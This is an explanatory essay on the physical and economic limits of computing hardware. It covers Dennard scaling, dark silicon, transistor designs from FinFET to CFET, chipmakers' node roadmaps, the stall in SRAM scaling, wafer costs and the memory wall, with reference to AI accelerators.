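# Physical and engineering limits to further improvement in computing hardware

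## How did chips improve, and what changed around 2005?

Since the 1940s, engineers have made computing hardware faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient by many factors of ten, and for most of that time they did so mainly by shrinking the transistor. The hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) came out of the same process. How much more hardware can improve depends on the gains left from shrinking transistors, the gains available by other means, and the physical limits on both. One such limit appeared in the early 2000s, when smaller transistors stopped running proportionally cooler.

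### Transistors, chips and performance

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Current flows through a short strip of silicon, the channel, when the voltage on a nearby electrode, the gate, exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the channel blocks nearly all of the current. Most digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits, which pair a transistor that conducts when its gate voltage is high with one that conducts when its gate voltage is low. Since one of the two is always off while the pair holds a value, very little current runs through the pair during that time, and it uses most of its energy when it switches.

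Manufacturers build these circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cut each wafer into rectangular dies. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (Ghose, 2024) defines a chip as an integrated circuit made of one or more dies. A chip usually sits in a package that connects it to the rest of the machine. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and the length in its name, such as "2 nm", is no longer an actual measurement. At the 2 nm node, the densest metal wires repeat every 20 to 22 nanometers and the gates every 42 to 45, according to Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling*, a set of slides from the Belgian research center imec.

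AI chips mostly do arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. One such operation is called a FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, and FLOP/J (operations per joule) measures energy efficiency. A data center's speed is its efficiency multiplied by the watts it can draw, so efficiency matters a great deal when power is limited.

"Performance" can mean several things: operations per second, transistors per square millimeter, energy per operation, or cost. These have improved at different rates, so a claim that chips have improved "by a factor of X" means little unless it specifies the measure. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, compared a then-current Intel Core i5 processor with the Intel 4004 of 1971, the first commercial microprocessor. Performance had risen 3,500-fold and energy efficiency 90,000-fold, while the price of a transistor had fallen by a factor of 60,000.

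### Moore's law

Moore's law describes an observed trend in the number of transistors on an integrated circuit. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years from about 1980. The trend became an industry target, though no physical principle requires it. Chipmakers usually met this target by shrinking every linear dimension to about 0.7 of its former size, which halved the area of each transistor.

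The transistor count has stayed very close to the revised forecast. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors, as Lizy John recalled at *The Microprocessor at 50* (2021), a panel at the computer architecture conference ISCA. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2024) give counts for three of Nvidia's large graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip now used for much of the world's AI work: 7.1 billion in 2014, 21.1 billion in 2017 and 54.2 billion in 2020. From the 4004 to the 2020 GPU, the count doubled about 24.5 times in 49 years, or once every two years. Counts can also rise because dies get larger, so this growth is weaker evidence about density than it looks.

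Moore said the point of his 1965 paper was cheaper electronics. Each new node costs more per square millimeter, as Holt explains, so the price of a transistor falls only if density rises faster than that cost. Moore's law does not cover heat, which a companion rule kept manageable for three decades.

### Why smaller transistors used to run cool

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out that rule in a 1974 paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The rule follows from the energy a switch consumes.

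A logic gate (a small circuit of a few transistors) behaves like a capacitor that the power supply fills and empties. Let C be its capacitance, meaning the charge it holds per volt, and V the supply voltage. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame take the cycle in two steps. Charging the gate turns CV²/2 into heat and stores another CV²/2; discharging turns the stored half into heat as well. One full cycle therefore costs CV². If the clock ticks f times a second and the gate goes through a cycle on a fraction α of the ticks, its switching power is

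P = α × C × V² × f

Now divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, and divide the voltage by k too.

A gate's capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer under it. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so the capacitance falls by a factor of k.

Delay is the time the current I takes to move the charge CV, or CV/I. The current is the channel's width times the charge per unit area times the speed of the electrons. The width falls by a factor of k. The charge per unit area stays the same, because the thinner insulator raises it by k and the lower voltage cuts it by k. The speed also stays the same, because voltage and distance shrink together and leave the electric field unchanged. So I falls by k. Since C and V each fall by k too, the delay falls by k, and the clock can run k times faster.

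Power per transistor is then (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, or 1/k². Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so power per unit of area stays the same. This is Dennard scaling. With k = 1.4, roughly one node, a chip of a given size has twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, so it could do 2.8 times the work with the same power.

If the voltage stays fixed, capacitance still falls by a factor of k. In very short transistors, where the electrons already move near their top speed, the current stays about the same, so the delay also falls by k and the designer can still raise the clock by k. But V² no longer falls, so power per transistor changes by a factor of (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, which means it stays the same. Each square millimeter holds k² as many transistors, so power per square millimeter rises by k². The table gives the factor by which each quantity changes over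 one generation with k = 1.4.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Energy per switching cycle | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

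With the voltage fixed, the heat from each square millimeter doubles at every new node if designers keep raising the clock speed, and rises 40% even if they leave it unchanged. Energy per operation still falls, but far more slowly than before.

Voltage stopped falling because a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold voltage, and a transistor with a very low threshold leaks too much current when switched off.

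### The power wall and the turn to many cores

Dennard scaling was thus necessary for Moore's law, but not sufficient. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) explains that without it, a device would eventually melt as designers kept adding transistors. Samavedam puts the practical "power wall" near 100 watts per square centimeter. A chip that started there and doubled its power density at each node would reach 800 watts per square centimeter after three nodes.

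Ghose reports that the maximum power of Intel's high-end processors rose from 3.5 watts in 1989 to 34.5 watts in 1999. Engineers at the time warned that heat per unit area would approach that of a nuclear reactor by the mid-2000s. Power rose partly because architects were using transistors for increasingly elaborate ways to speed up a single program. Those methods were also reaching their limits, because they depend on finding instructions that can run at the same time, and most programs contain a limited number of these.

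Some writers date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000 and others to the middle of that decade, as one would expect, since the rule failed gradually. Its effect on products is easier to date. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz. Its successor, the Core 2 Duo, had two simpler processing units (cores) on one chip, and its first desktop versions peaked at 2.67 GHz. IBM's POWER4 had already combined two cores on a chip, running at 1.1 GHz and using 115 watts.

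The advantage of using more, slower cores follows from the power formula. Over a certain range, voltage can be lowered along with clock frequency, and power then falls with the cube of the frequency. A core at 80% of its full clock frequency uses about 51% of the power, so two of them use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times the work. Once the voltage reaches the lowest level at which the circuit is reliable, slowing the clock further reduces power only in proportion to the frequency.

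The speedup from adding cores also depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. If a fraction p of the work can be split among n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as 1/((1 − p) + p/n). A program that is 90% parallel runs 6.4 times faster on 16 cores than on one, and can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores are added. Clock speeds later rose again as manufacturing and design improved, but more slowly than before.

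### Dark silicon

Adding cores did not solve the heat problem. As the last column of the table shows, at an unchanged clock speed each node brings twice the transistors and 1.4 times the heat per unit area, so a chip at its thermal limit can run only about 71% of its transistors at once. The number in use then grows 1.4-fold per generation instead of doubling. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, the industry expected to go from 4 cores to 16 over two nodes but got 8, or about 1.4 times as many per node.

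The silicon that a chip must keep unpowered to stay within its power limit became known as "dark silicon". The best-known forecast of it, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011), combined three models. The first projected the area, speed and power of transistors over five further generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm, under both the industry's official roadmap and a more conservative forecast. The second used data on real processors to work out the least power and area that a core of any given speed needs. The third estimated how fast different arrangements of cores would run twelve parallel programs from PARSEC, a standard test suite. The researchers then searched for the best chip at each node, adding cores until they ran out of area (111 square millimeters) or power (125 watts), or until doubling the cores gained less than 10%. Any leftover area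 counted as dark. The two budgets come to about 113 watts per square centimeter, close to Samavedam's wall.

If chips followed the official roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark, meaning powered off, at 22 nm, and more than half would be dark at 8 nm. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9-fold, compared with 32-fold if performance doubled at every node. The conservative forecast gave a 3.7-fold speedup, but it ended in 2018 rather than 2024.

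The "more than half" figure reflects the limits of software as well as heat. Even when the power budget was raised to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs gained no more than tenfold, because they could not keep more cores busy. Much of the dark area was therefore silicon that the software could not use. The same method was also applied to ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into a very large number of independent pieces. For that task, the best chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. Neural network arithmetic splits up much more like graphics than like most of the PARSEC programs, so the "more than half" figure is a poor guide to AI accelerators, the chips built for that arithmetic.

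The forecast's roadmap scenario was too optimistic about transistors. Applied to one Intel laptop processor, it implied a clock of 11.78 GHz at 8 nm, and no mass-market chip has come near that. The conservative scenario was more accurate on timing, since Samavedam's data include a 7 nm graphics processor from 2018. The prediction of large permanently dark areas is harder to judge, because designers found alternatives to leaving areas off. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar already disputed it in 2011 in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. In *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025), "dark silicon" includes cores that run at reduced frequency as well as cores that are off. Designers also filled spare area with circuits for particular tasks, as *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) describes. A video decoder that is off most of the day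 uses little power, and when on, it needs far less energy than a general-purpose core to do the same job. The power budget also changed. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had held theirs at 125 watts while noting that the power of real GPUs was gradually rising.

### Koomey's law

The effect of the end of Dennard scaling is clearest in the record of energy efficiency. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that the number of computations a machine performs per unit of energy at full load doubles at a steady rate. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD reviewed the record in Electronic Design in 2016. Efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to 2000, an increase of more than ten billion times. The trend began with vacuum tubes, before the transistor was invented. After 2000, the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years.

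*Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey) explains that the original 2011 study had not examined the years after 2000 separately, and that re-analysis revealed a slower rate of improvement in that period. New figures from AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the same line. At the earlier rate, doubling every 1.6 years, efficiency increases about 76-fold in a decade, compared with about 14-fold at the slower rate of doubling every 2.6 years.

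Laptops avoided much of this slowdown for a while. They run at full output only 1 or 2% of the time, and engineers could save energy the rest of the time by shutting down idle parts. As a result, AMD's notebook chips doubled their efficiency in typical use every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. Heavily loaded machines have less idle time in which to save energy. Koomey and Naffziger found that the servers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which were much busier than those of ordinary companies, improved at about the slower rate of efficiency at full output.

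The energy efficiency of supercomputers, which also work near capacity, has doubled slightly faster than every 2.6 years. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) reports that their maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The data covered 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500 ranking, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. The supercomputers' performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years. If both trends applied to the same machine, its power consumption would have grown by about 7% a year and nearly tripled over the period.

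## Can transistors keep shrinking, and does it still pay?

Transistors kept shrinking after the early 2000s even though their supply voltage had almost stopped falling. They are still shrinking, but more slowly, and each new node costs more per wafer than the last. How long they keep shrinking depends partly on physics and partly on whether the extra density is worth the price.

### What stops a transistor from shrinking

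An electron crossing a transistor leaves one terminal, the source, passes through the channel and arrives at another, the drain. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel holds most electrons back, and the gate sets the height of that barrier. A few electrons always have enough heat energy to get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so below the threshold the current follows

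I ∝ exp(qV / nkT)

Here V is the gate voltage, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The factor n describes how strongly the gate controls the barrier. At n = 1, one volt on the gate moves the barrier by one electronvolt; in a real transistor n is slightly larger. Changing the current tenfold takes a gate voltage change of n × (kT/q) × ln 10. For n = 1, that is 60 millivolts at room temperature and about 71 millivolts in a chip running at 85 °C.

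This floor keeps supply voltages high. For the current at zero gate voltage to be 100,000 times smaller than the current at the threshold, the threshold must be at least 300 millivolts, and the supply must be well above that for the transistor to switch quickly. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten, on chips with tens of billions of transistors. Intel measured its newest process, 18A-P, at 0.75 volts, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). Circuits can run at lower voltages, and a 2 nm test chip for neural network arithmetic from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, worked below 0.38 volts. TSMC reported that the chip was most energy-efficient at 0.5 volts but performed the most operations per square millimeter at 1.2 volts, because circuits are slower at lower voltages and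 need more silicon to do the same work.

TSMC's N2 transistors need 60.1 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current, as LaPedus (2024) reported from the International Electron Devices Meeting. That is within about 1% of the physical limit, so better gates can do little more than maintain this figure as the channel gets shorter.

Preserving it is hard because the drain has an electric field too. In a long transistor that field hardly reaches the barrier. In a short one it pulls the barrier down, so the transistor leaks more and n rises. These are short-channel effects. A textbook approximation gives the distance over which the drain's influence fades as

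λ = √( (εs/εi) × ts × ti / N )

where ts is the thickness of the channel, ti the thickness of the insulator under the gate, εs/εi the ratio of their permittivities (about 3 for silicon and silicon dioxide) and N the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers. The gate has to be roughly five times as long as λ or longer. With 5 nanometers of silicon and 1 nanometer of insulator, the shortest workable gate is about 19 nanometers long if it covers one side, 11 if it covers three and 10 if it covers all four.

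A thinner channel would allow a shorter gate, but then electrons start to tunnel. In quantum mechanics, an electron has some chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and that chance grows exponentially as the barrier gets narrower. For a simple rectangular barrier 0.3 electronvolts high, with the effective electron mass typical of silicon, each nanometer removed from the channel's length multiplies the tunneling current by about 12. At a length of 5 nanometers, roughly as many electrons go through the barrier as over it, and at 3 nanometers, about 60 times as many go through as over. The gate controls this current poorly, since raising the barrier reduces tunneling much less than it reduces the flow over the top.

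Neither effect limits density directly, because the channel takes up only part of the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. The rest has to fit a metal contact and two insulating spacers. Narrower contacts have more resistance and thinner spacers add capacitance, so both slow the transistor.

### From fins to stacked transistors

Chipmakers have responded mostly by changing the transistor's shape. In the flat transistors of earlier decades, the gate lay on top of the channel. The FinFET, the standard design of the 2010s, turns the channel into an upright fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it. This reduces leakage and lets the gate work at a lower voltage. But there are limits to how tall the fins can be and how close together they can stand, and a designer who wants more current has to add a whole fin.

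The nanosheet transistor, also known as gate-all-around, replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets and surrounds each with the gate. Samsung began shipping it in 2022, and TSMC adopted it at N2. The design improves the gate's control and lets designers freely choose the width of the sheets, making them wide for speed or narrow for low power.

At this point the main problem becomes the space between transistors rather than their length. The n-type transistor (on at a high gate voltage) and p-type transistor (on at a low one) of a CMOS pair need a gap between them. The forksheet, a proposal from imec, puts an insulating wall between neighboring transistors so they can sit closer together. In the first version, the wall ran between the n-type and p-type transistors of the same cell. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* gives three reasons for abandoning that version: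 the wall had to survive most of the manufacturing steps while being only 8 to 10 nanometers thick, it got in the way of the gate that n-type and p-type transistors usually share, and it left the gate touching only three sides of the channel. The new version moves the wall to the edge of the cell, where it can be 15 nanometers thick, and adds it late in the process. Etching the wall back by 5 nanometers lets the gate reach partly around the fourth side, which raised the current by about 25% in simulations.

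The complementary FET, or CFET, removes the gap by stacking the n-type and p-type transistors, in either order. Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, in the newsletter alwaysbecurious (2026). Samsung has now built CFETs with a gate pitch of 42 nanometers and three sheets in each transistor, and Intel has built working CFET inverters, the simplest logic gates, at 45 nanometers. These dimensions are realistic for a product, but the companies have made only a few working devices, far short of the billions a product needs on one die.

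CFETs make chips denser but not faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a ring of 15 inverters, a standard test of speed, at the three nodes planned for this design. At A7, the first node, the CFET circuit could match the speed of an N2 nanosheet circuit only after engineers had reduced its stray capacitance. At A5 it also needed the forksheet's wall. At A3 it needed silicon with a different crystal orientation in the upper and lower transistors, which can raise the current by up to 20%. Narrower cells require narrower sheets, which carry less current, so most of these improvements only keep the speed from falling.

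The last design on the roadmap, planned for A2 in about 2041, replaces the silicon channel with molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide, which naturally form sheets about three atoms thick. Reducing the channel's thickness from 5 nanometers to 0.7, with everything else unchanged, lowers λ from 1.9 nanometers to 0.7. Silicon that thin conducts badly. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, imec presented n-type and p-type transistors made from the new materials with production-size wafers and tools. Their contacts were at least 50 nanometers apart, slightly more than the gate pitch imec gives for today's N2, and the researchers got both materials onto one wafer only by transferring pieces from other wafers.

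### Moving the power wires to the back

Chips have traditionally received power from above, through the same stack of wiring that carries signals. That stack can have 15 or more metal layers, so power is lost on the way down, and the supply lines take up room that signals could use. Backside power delivery brings power in from underneath, through the thinned silicon. This shortens the path, allows thicker wires, and frees space on the front of the chip for signals.

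Intel's version of backside power delivery, PowerVia, arrived with its 18A process in 2025. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects directly to the source and drain of each transistor, which is harder to manufacture but saves more area. It will first appear in A16, which is otherwise close to an improved N2. Jones (2025) reports in *IEDM 2025* that makers of high-performance chips want backside power, while makers of phone chips do not because of its cost. A chipmaker can move power delivery to the back of the chip only once, though it can refine the wiring afterwards.

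### The roadmap in nanometers

Node names are only labels, so gate pitch and cell height are more useful. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits of a fixed height whose width is a multiple of the gate pitch. Gate pitch times cell height is therefore a fair measure of the area a piece of logic needs. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives both dimensions for every node in imec's plan, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

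| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Wiring tracks per cell | Pitch × height (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

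Logic density thus rises 3.2-fold in 12 years, or doubles about every 7 years. Doubling every two years would raise it 64-fold in that time.

Most of that gain comes from shorter cells. The gate pitch contributes a factor of 1.23 and the cell height a factor of 2.64. The gate pitch stays at 42 nanometers from A10 to A5, for about five years. Finer features explain only part of the reduction in height. Cell height equals the number of wiring tracks that run through the cell times the wire pitch, so dividing the height by the number of tracks gives a wire pitch of 22 nanometers at N2, about 18 at A10 and about 17 at A3. After A10, cells get shorter mainly because they hold fewer tracks. Backside power makes this possible by moving the supply lines out of the way, and CFETs by placing one transistor above the other, but a cell with three tracks has few left to remove.

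Imec's plan has changed over time. In June 2025 it expected cells at A10 to be 90 nanometers high, but the new roadmap puts them at 98. The new roadmap also does not reach the gate pitch that Samavedam gave for the 2 nm node until A14 and A10. Actual products differ from the roadmap too. Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nanometers and cells at least 160 nanometers high, so its cells take up about 26% more area than those of imec's N2. The roadmap describes what a research center considers feasible, and no manufacturer has promised to follow it. A later section covers how earlier roadmaps of this kind fared.

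### What TSMC promises for A16 and A14

Chipmakers' plans show the slower pace continuing for the next few years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists TSMC's stated gains for each node. A customer can get the full increase in speed or the full reduction in power, but not both.

| Comparison | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density | Volume production |
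|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 against N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 |
| A14 against N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.2× | 2028 |

"Chip density" assumes a die that is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. For logic alone, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025) puts A14's density gain at 1.23 times, almost exactly what imec's dimensions imply. A14 appears to be on schedule. TSMC plans trial production in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*) and released a nearly final version of the design kit in late November. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 is 14% faster or uses 23% less power than N2P, which is a tougher comparison because N2P is slightly faster than N2.

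Two processes derived from A14 are due in 2029. A13 is the same process with every length reduced by about 3%, which saves 6% of the area. A12 adds backside power for AI and other high-performance chips.

For AI, the power column matters most. A chip that does the same work with 25 to 30% less power is 1.33 to 1.43 times as efficient. N2 entered production in 2025 and A14 follows in 2028, so at this rate better transistors alone double energy efficiency every six to seven years. Koomey and Naffziger's trend for whole machines, a doubling every 2.6 years, would give a factor of 2.2 over the same three years. For that trend to continue, most of the improvement would have to come from sources other than better transistors.

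These percentages come from the seller and are given without absolute units. Jones combined TSMC's announced power savings from the 28 nm node to N2 and got an improvement of less than ninefold. A bar chart in TSMC's talk on N2 showed a larger improvement, with a 55% gain for the last step, where the company had announced 30%. The final paper did not include the chart, and Jones could not explain the difference.

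### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, has shrunk less than logic. It normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. These are among the smallest on the chip and must stay closely matched, so random variation between them makes the cell hard to shrink.

TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometers at the N5 node, which went into production in 2020. The first version of N3 reduced it by 5%, to 0.0199, but N3E, the version most customers use, went back to 0.021. Over the same step, transistor density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). The article gives the example of a hypothetical chip with ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. At N16, an older node, the chip would measure 255 square millimeters, with SRAM taking up 17.6% of the area. At N5 it would measure 56 square millimeters,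 with SRAM taking up 22.5%. At N3 it would measure 44 square millimeters, and the SRAM, no smaller than at N5, would take up nearly 30%.

Sources disagree about the size of the SRAM cell in N2. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, written before TSMC presented the process in December 2024, gives 0.0175 square micrometers, which would have been a sizable recovery in scaling. Jones points out that the paper TSMC then presented contained no cell size. A second TSMC paper two months later did, and its summary on the company's research page, TSMC's *Memory*, gives a cell of 0.021 square micrometers and a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimeter, 1.1 times that of the previous node. So the cell did not shrink at N2. The smaller figure may have been worked out from the published densities of N3E and N2, since 0.021 multiplied by their ratio (31.8 to 38) is almost exactly 0.0175.

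The extra density came from reducing the circuitry around the cells, which reads and writes the SRAM array's columns. The more cells share a column wire, the less of this circuitry the array needs. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports that nanosheet transistors, which leak less for a given current, let TSMC put 512 cells on a wire instead of 256. Cells now fill about 80% of the array, up from 67.5% at the 7 nm node. Removing all the surrounding circuitry would make the array only 1.25 times as dense, so this method can't increase density much further. Intel's densest 18A cell also measures 0.021 square micrometers.

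TSMC's A14 process should finally bring a smaller SRAM cell. In October 2026, *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that TSMC would shrink the cell by more than 19%, to below 0.017 square micrometers. A December article on the same site, *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), gives the same figure from the paper TSMC is to present at IEDM on December 12. At that size, about 1.24 times as many bits fit in a given area. That is the cell's total improvement between 2020 and 2028, while logic density more than doubles by TSMC's figures. The cell may shrink again at A10, where imec's layouts for a forksheet SRAM cell are 22% smaller than those for a nanosheet cell at A14.

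The stall makes on-chip memory a growing share of the cost of each AI chip die. Some designers avoid this by making the memory on a separate die, using an older, cheaper node, and stacking the two dies, as AMD has done since 2022.

### Printing finer lines

Costs have risen partly because of lithography, the step that prints the circuit's pattern onto the wafer with light. The narrowest line a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The most advanced machines, all made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Those in general use have an NA of 0.33 and can print lines as narrow as 13 nanometers, so a line and the gap next to it take up at least 26 nanometers, more than the 22 nanometer wire pitch of N2.

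Chipmakers can print a finer pattern by dividing it between two or more exposures, but each exposure needs its own mask and another pass through a very expensive machine. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, attributes part of the higher cost of TSMC's first N3 process to these extra exposures. For N3E, TSMC saved money by returning some layers to a single exposure and accepting a lower transistor density.

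The other way is a larger aperture. ASML's High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55 and print lines 8 nanometers wide, which allows a pitch of 16 nanometers. Intel accepted the first commercial one in December 2025 and intends to use them for its 14A process. TSMC has no plans to use High-NA in any node through 2029. Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, called the machines "very, very expensive" and said the company's engineers kept finding ways to do without them. The wires planned for A3 have a pitch of 12 to 16 nanometers, which is at or beyond the limit of what High-NA can print in one exposure. For that node, imec suggests a further generation of machines with an aperture of 0.75, which so far is only on ASML's roadmap.

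The rest of the factory has become more expensive too. Patel and Ahmad (2022) put TSMC's investment in the first two phases of its Arizona site, built for the N5 and N3 families, at $40 billion. Customers also have to pay for design, and moving from N2 to A14 requires new design software, licensed circuit blocks and methods. For customers who want to avoid that expense, TSMC offers N2U, a variant of N2 that improves logic density by only 2 or 3%. TSMC (2026) likewise stresses that A14 designs will carry over to A13 unchanged.

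### Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

For decades, density rose by a much larger factor at each node than the price of a wafer, so transistors kept getting cheaper.

Patel and Ahmad concluded in December 2022 that with TSMC's N3, shrinking had begun to cost more, and that Moore's law was dead in economic terms. A few months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists that the idea of chips getting cheaper over time was "a story of the past", according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. Huang was defending a price increase at the time, so his remark is weak evidence by itself.

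The figures for N2 are better evidence. Jones, whose firm TechInsights sells models of chip costs, puts the volume price of an N3 wafer thousands of dollars below $20,000. According to a widely repeated report, TSMC was charging $30,000 for an N2 wafer. If so, an N2 wafer would cost more than 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density, and each transistor would cost at least 30% more. SRAM is only 1.1 times as dense on N2, so each bit of SRAM would cost at least 36% more.

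Jones did not believe the $30,000 figure. TechInsights estimated a lower price for N2, and similar rumors that an N3 wafer cost $20,000 to $25,000 had turned out to be too high. Large customers also pay much less than small ones. But even if an N3 wafer cost the full $20,000, an N2 wafer would have to cost less than $23,000, well below $30,000, for its transistors to be cheaper. If an N3 wafer cost $18,000, the N2 wafer would have to cost less than $20,700. Jones gives no exact estimate for N2, so a small fall in cost per transistor remains possible, though a stall or a rise fits the published numbers better.

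Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people counting different things. At launch, a new process has low yields and a high price, so it compares poorly with a mature one, but the gap narrows as yields improve. A wafer's price also includes TSMC's profit, which can grow when demand is strong even if manufacturing costs do not. Jones expected a price of $30,000 to push customers toward Intel and Samsung. The wafer price excludes design costs, which add a lot to the cost of each chip when a design sells in small numbers.

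The coming A14 node can make transistors cheaper only if its wafers cost less than 1.2 times as much as N2 wafers. Over the whole imec roadmap, density grows by about 10% a year, so the cost per transistor falls only if wafer prices rise more slowly than that.

A new node can still be worth using when its transistors cost more, because it also saves power. A large AI die of 800 square millimeters might draw 700 watts around the clock. About 65 such dies fit on a wafer, so raising the wafer price from $20,000 to $30,000 adds roughly $150 to the cost of each die, or $300 per working die if half are defective. Over five years, the die would use about 30,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $2,450 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. N2's stated 30% power saving would be worth about $740. A data center with a fixed supply of electricity gains more, since it can use the saved power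 to run additional chips. A phone processor saves very little because it is idle for most of the day.

TSMC now plans its nodes around this difference. For phones and personal computers, it will offer a new process every year, with modest gains and reuse of existing designs where possible. For AI and other high-performance chips, it will offer a new process every two years, first A16 and then A12. These will have backside power and larger improvements, but they will also cost more, which TSMC expects these customers to accept.

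## Why does moving data cost more than computing?

Better transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, but the time and energy needed to fetch the numbers a processor works on have fallen much more slowly. When memory cannot deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, a faster processor does not make the program run faster. Engineers call this limit the memory wall.

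### The original forecast

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, made the term known with a short calculation. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory made of SRAM. Suppose a fraction p of memory accesses find their data in the cache, which takes time tc, and the rest go to DRAM, the slower main memory, which takes time tm. The average access then takes

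t = p × tc + (1 − p) × tm

At least one instruction in five accesses memory, so once the average access takes more than five processor cycles, the program's speed depends entirely on memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache served 99% of accesses, that processors got 80% faster each year and that DRAM got 7% faster. On those assumptions the average access would take 1.5 cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010.

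They added that their forecast was probably wrong, and processors did stop improving at that rate when clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. Ertl, in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, also found a flaw in the argument. The 1% of accesses that miss the cache are for data the program has not used before, so their number depends on how much data the program uses, not on how many instructions it runs. A program that works on the same small set of data for a long time rarely needs DRAM. Ertl accepted that the gap between processors and memory was widening, and that programs which reuse little data could be slowed by it. A large language model reuses little data when it generates text, because for every new token (a word or piece of a word) it has to read billions of weights, the numbers set during training.

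### Energy and distance

Designers arrange memory in levels, from small and fast to large and slow. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that SRAM, the fastest level, costs over 100 times as much per byte as DRAM. AI accelerators keep most of their data in HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies placed next to the processor. Ordinary DRAM, sold under the name DDR, sits farther away on the circuit board, and flash storage is slower and cheaper still. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's 2025 Ironwood chip has 128 MiB of SRAM for its main working data and 192 GiB of HBM, about 1,500 times as much.

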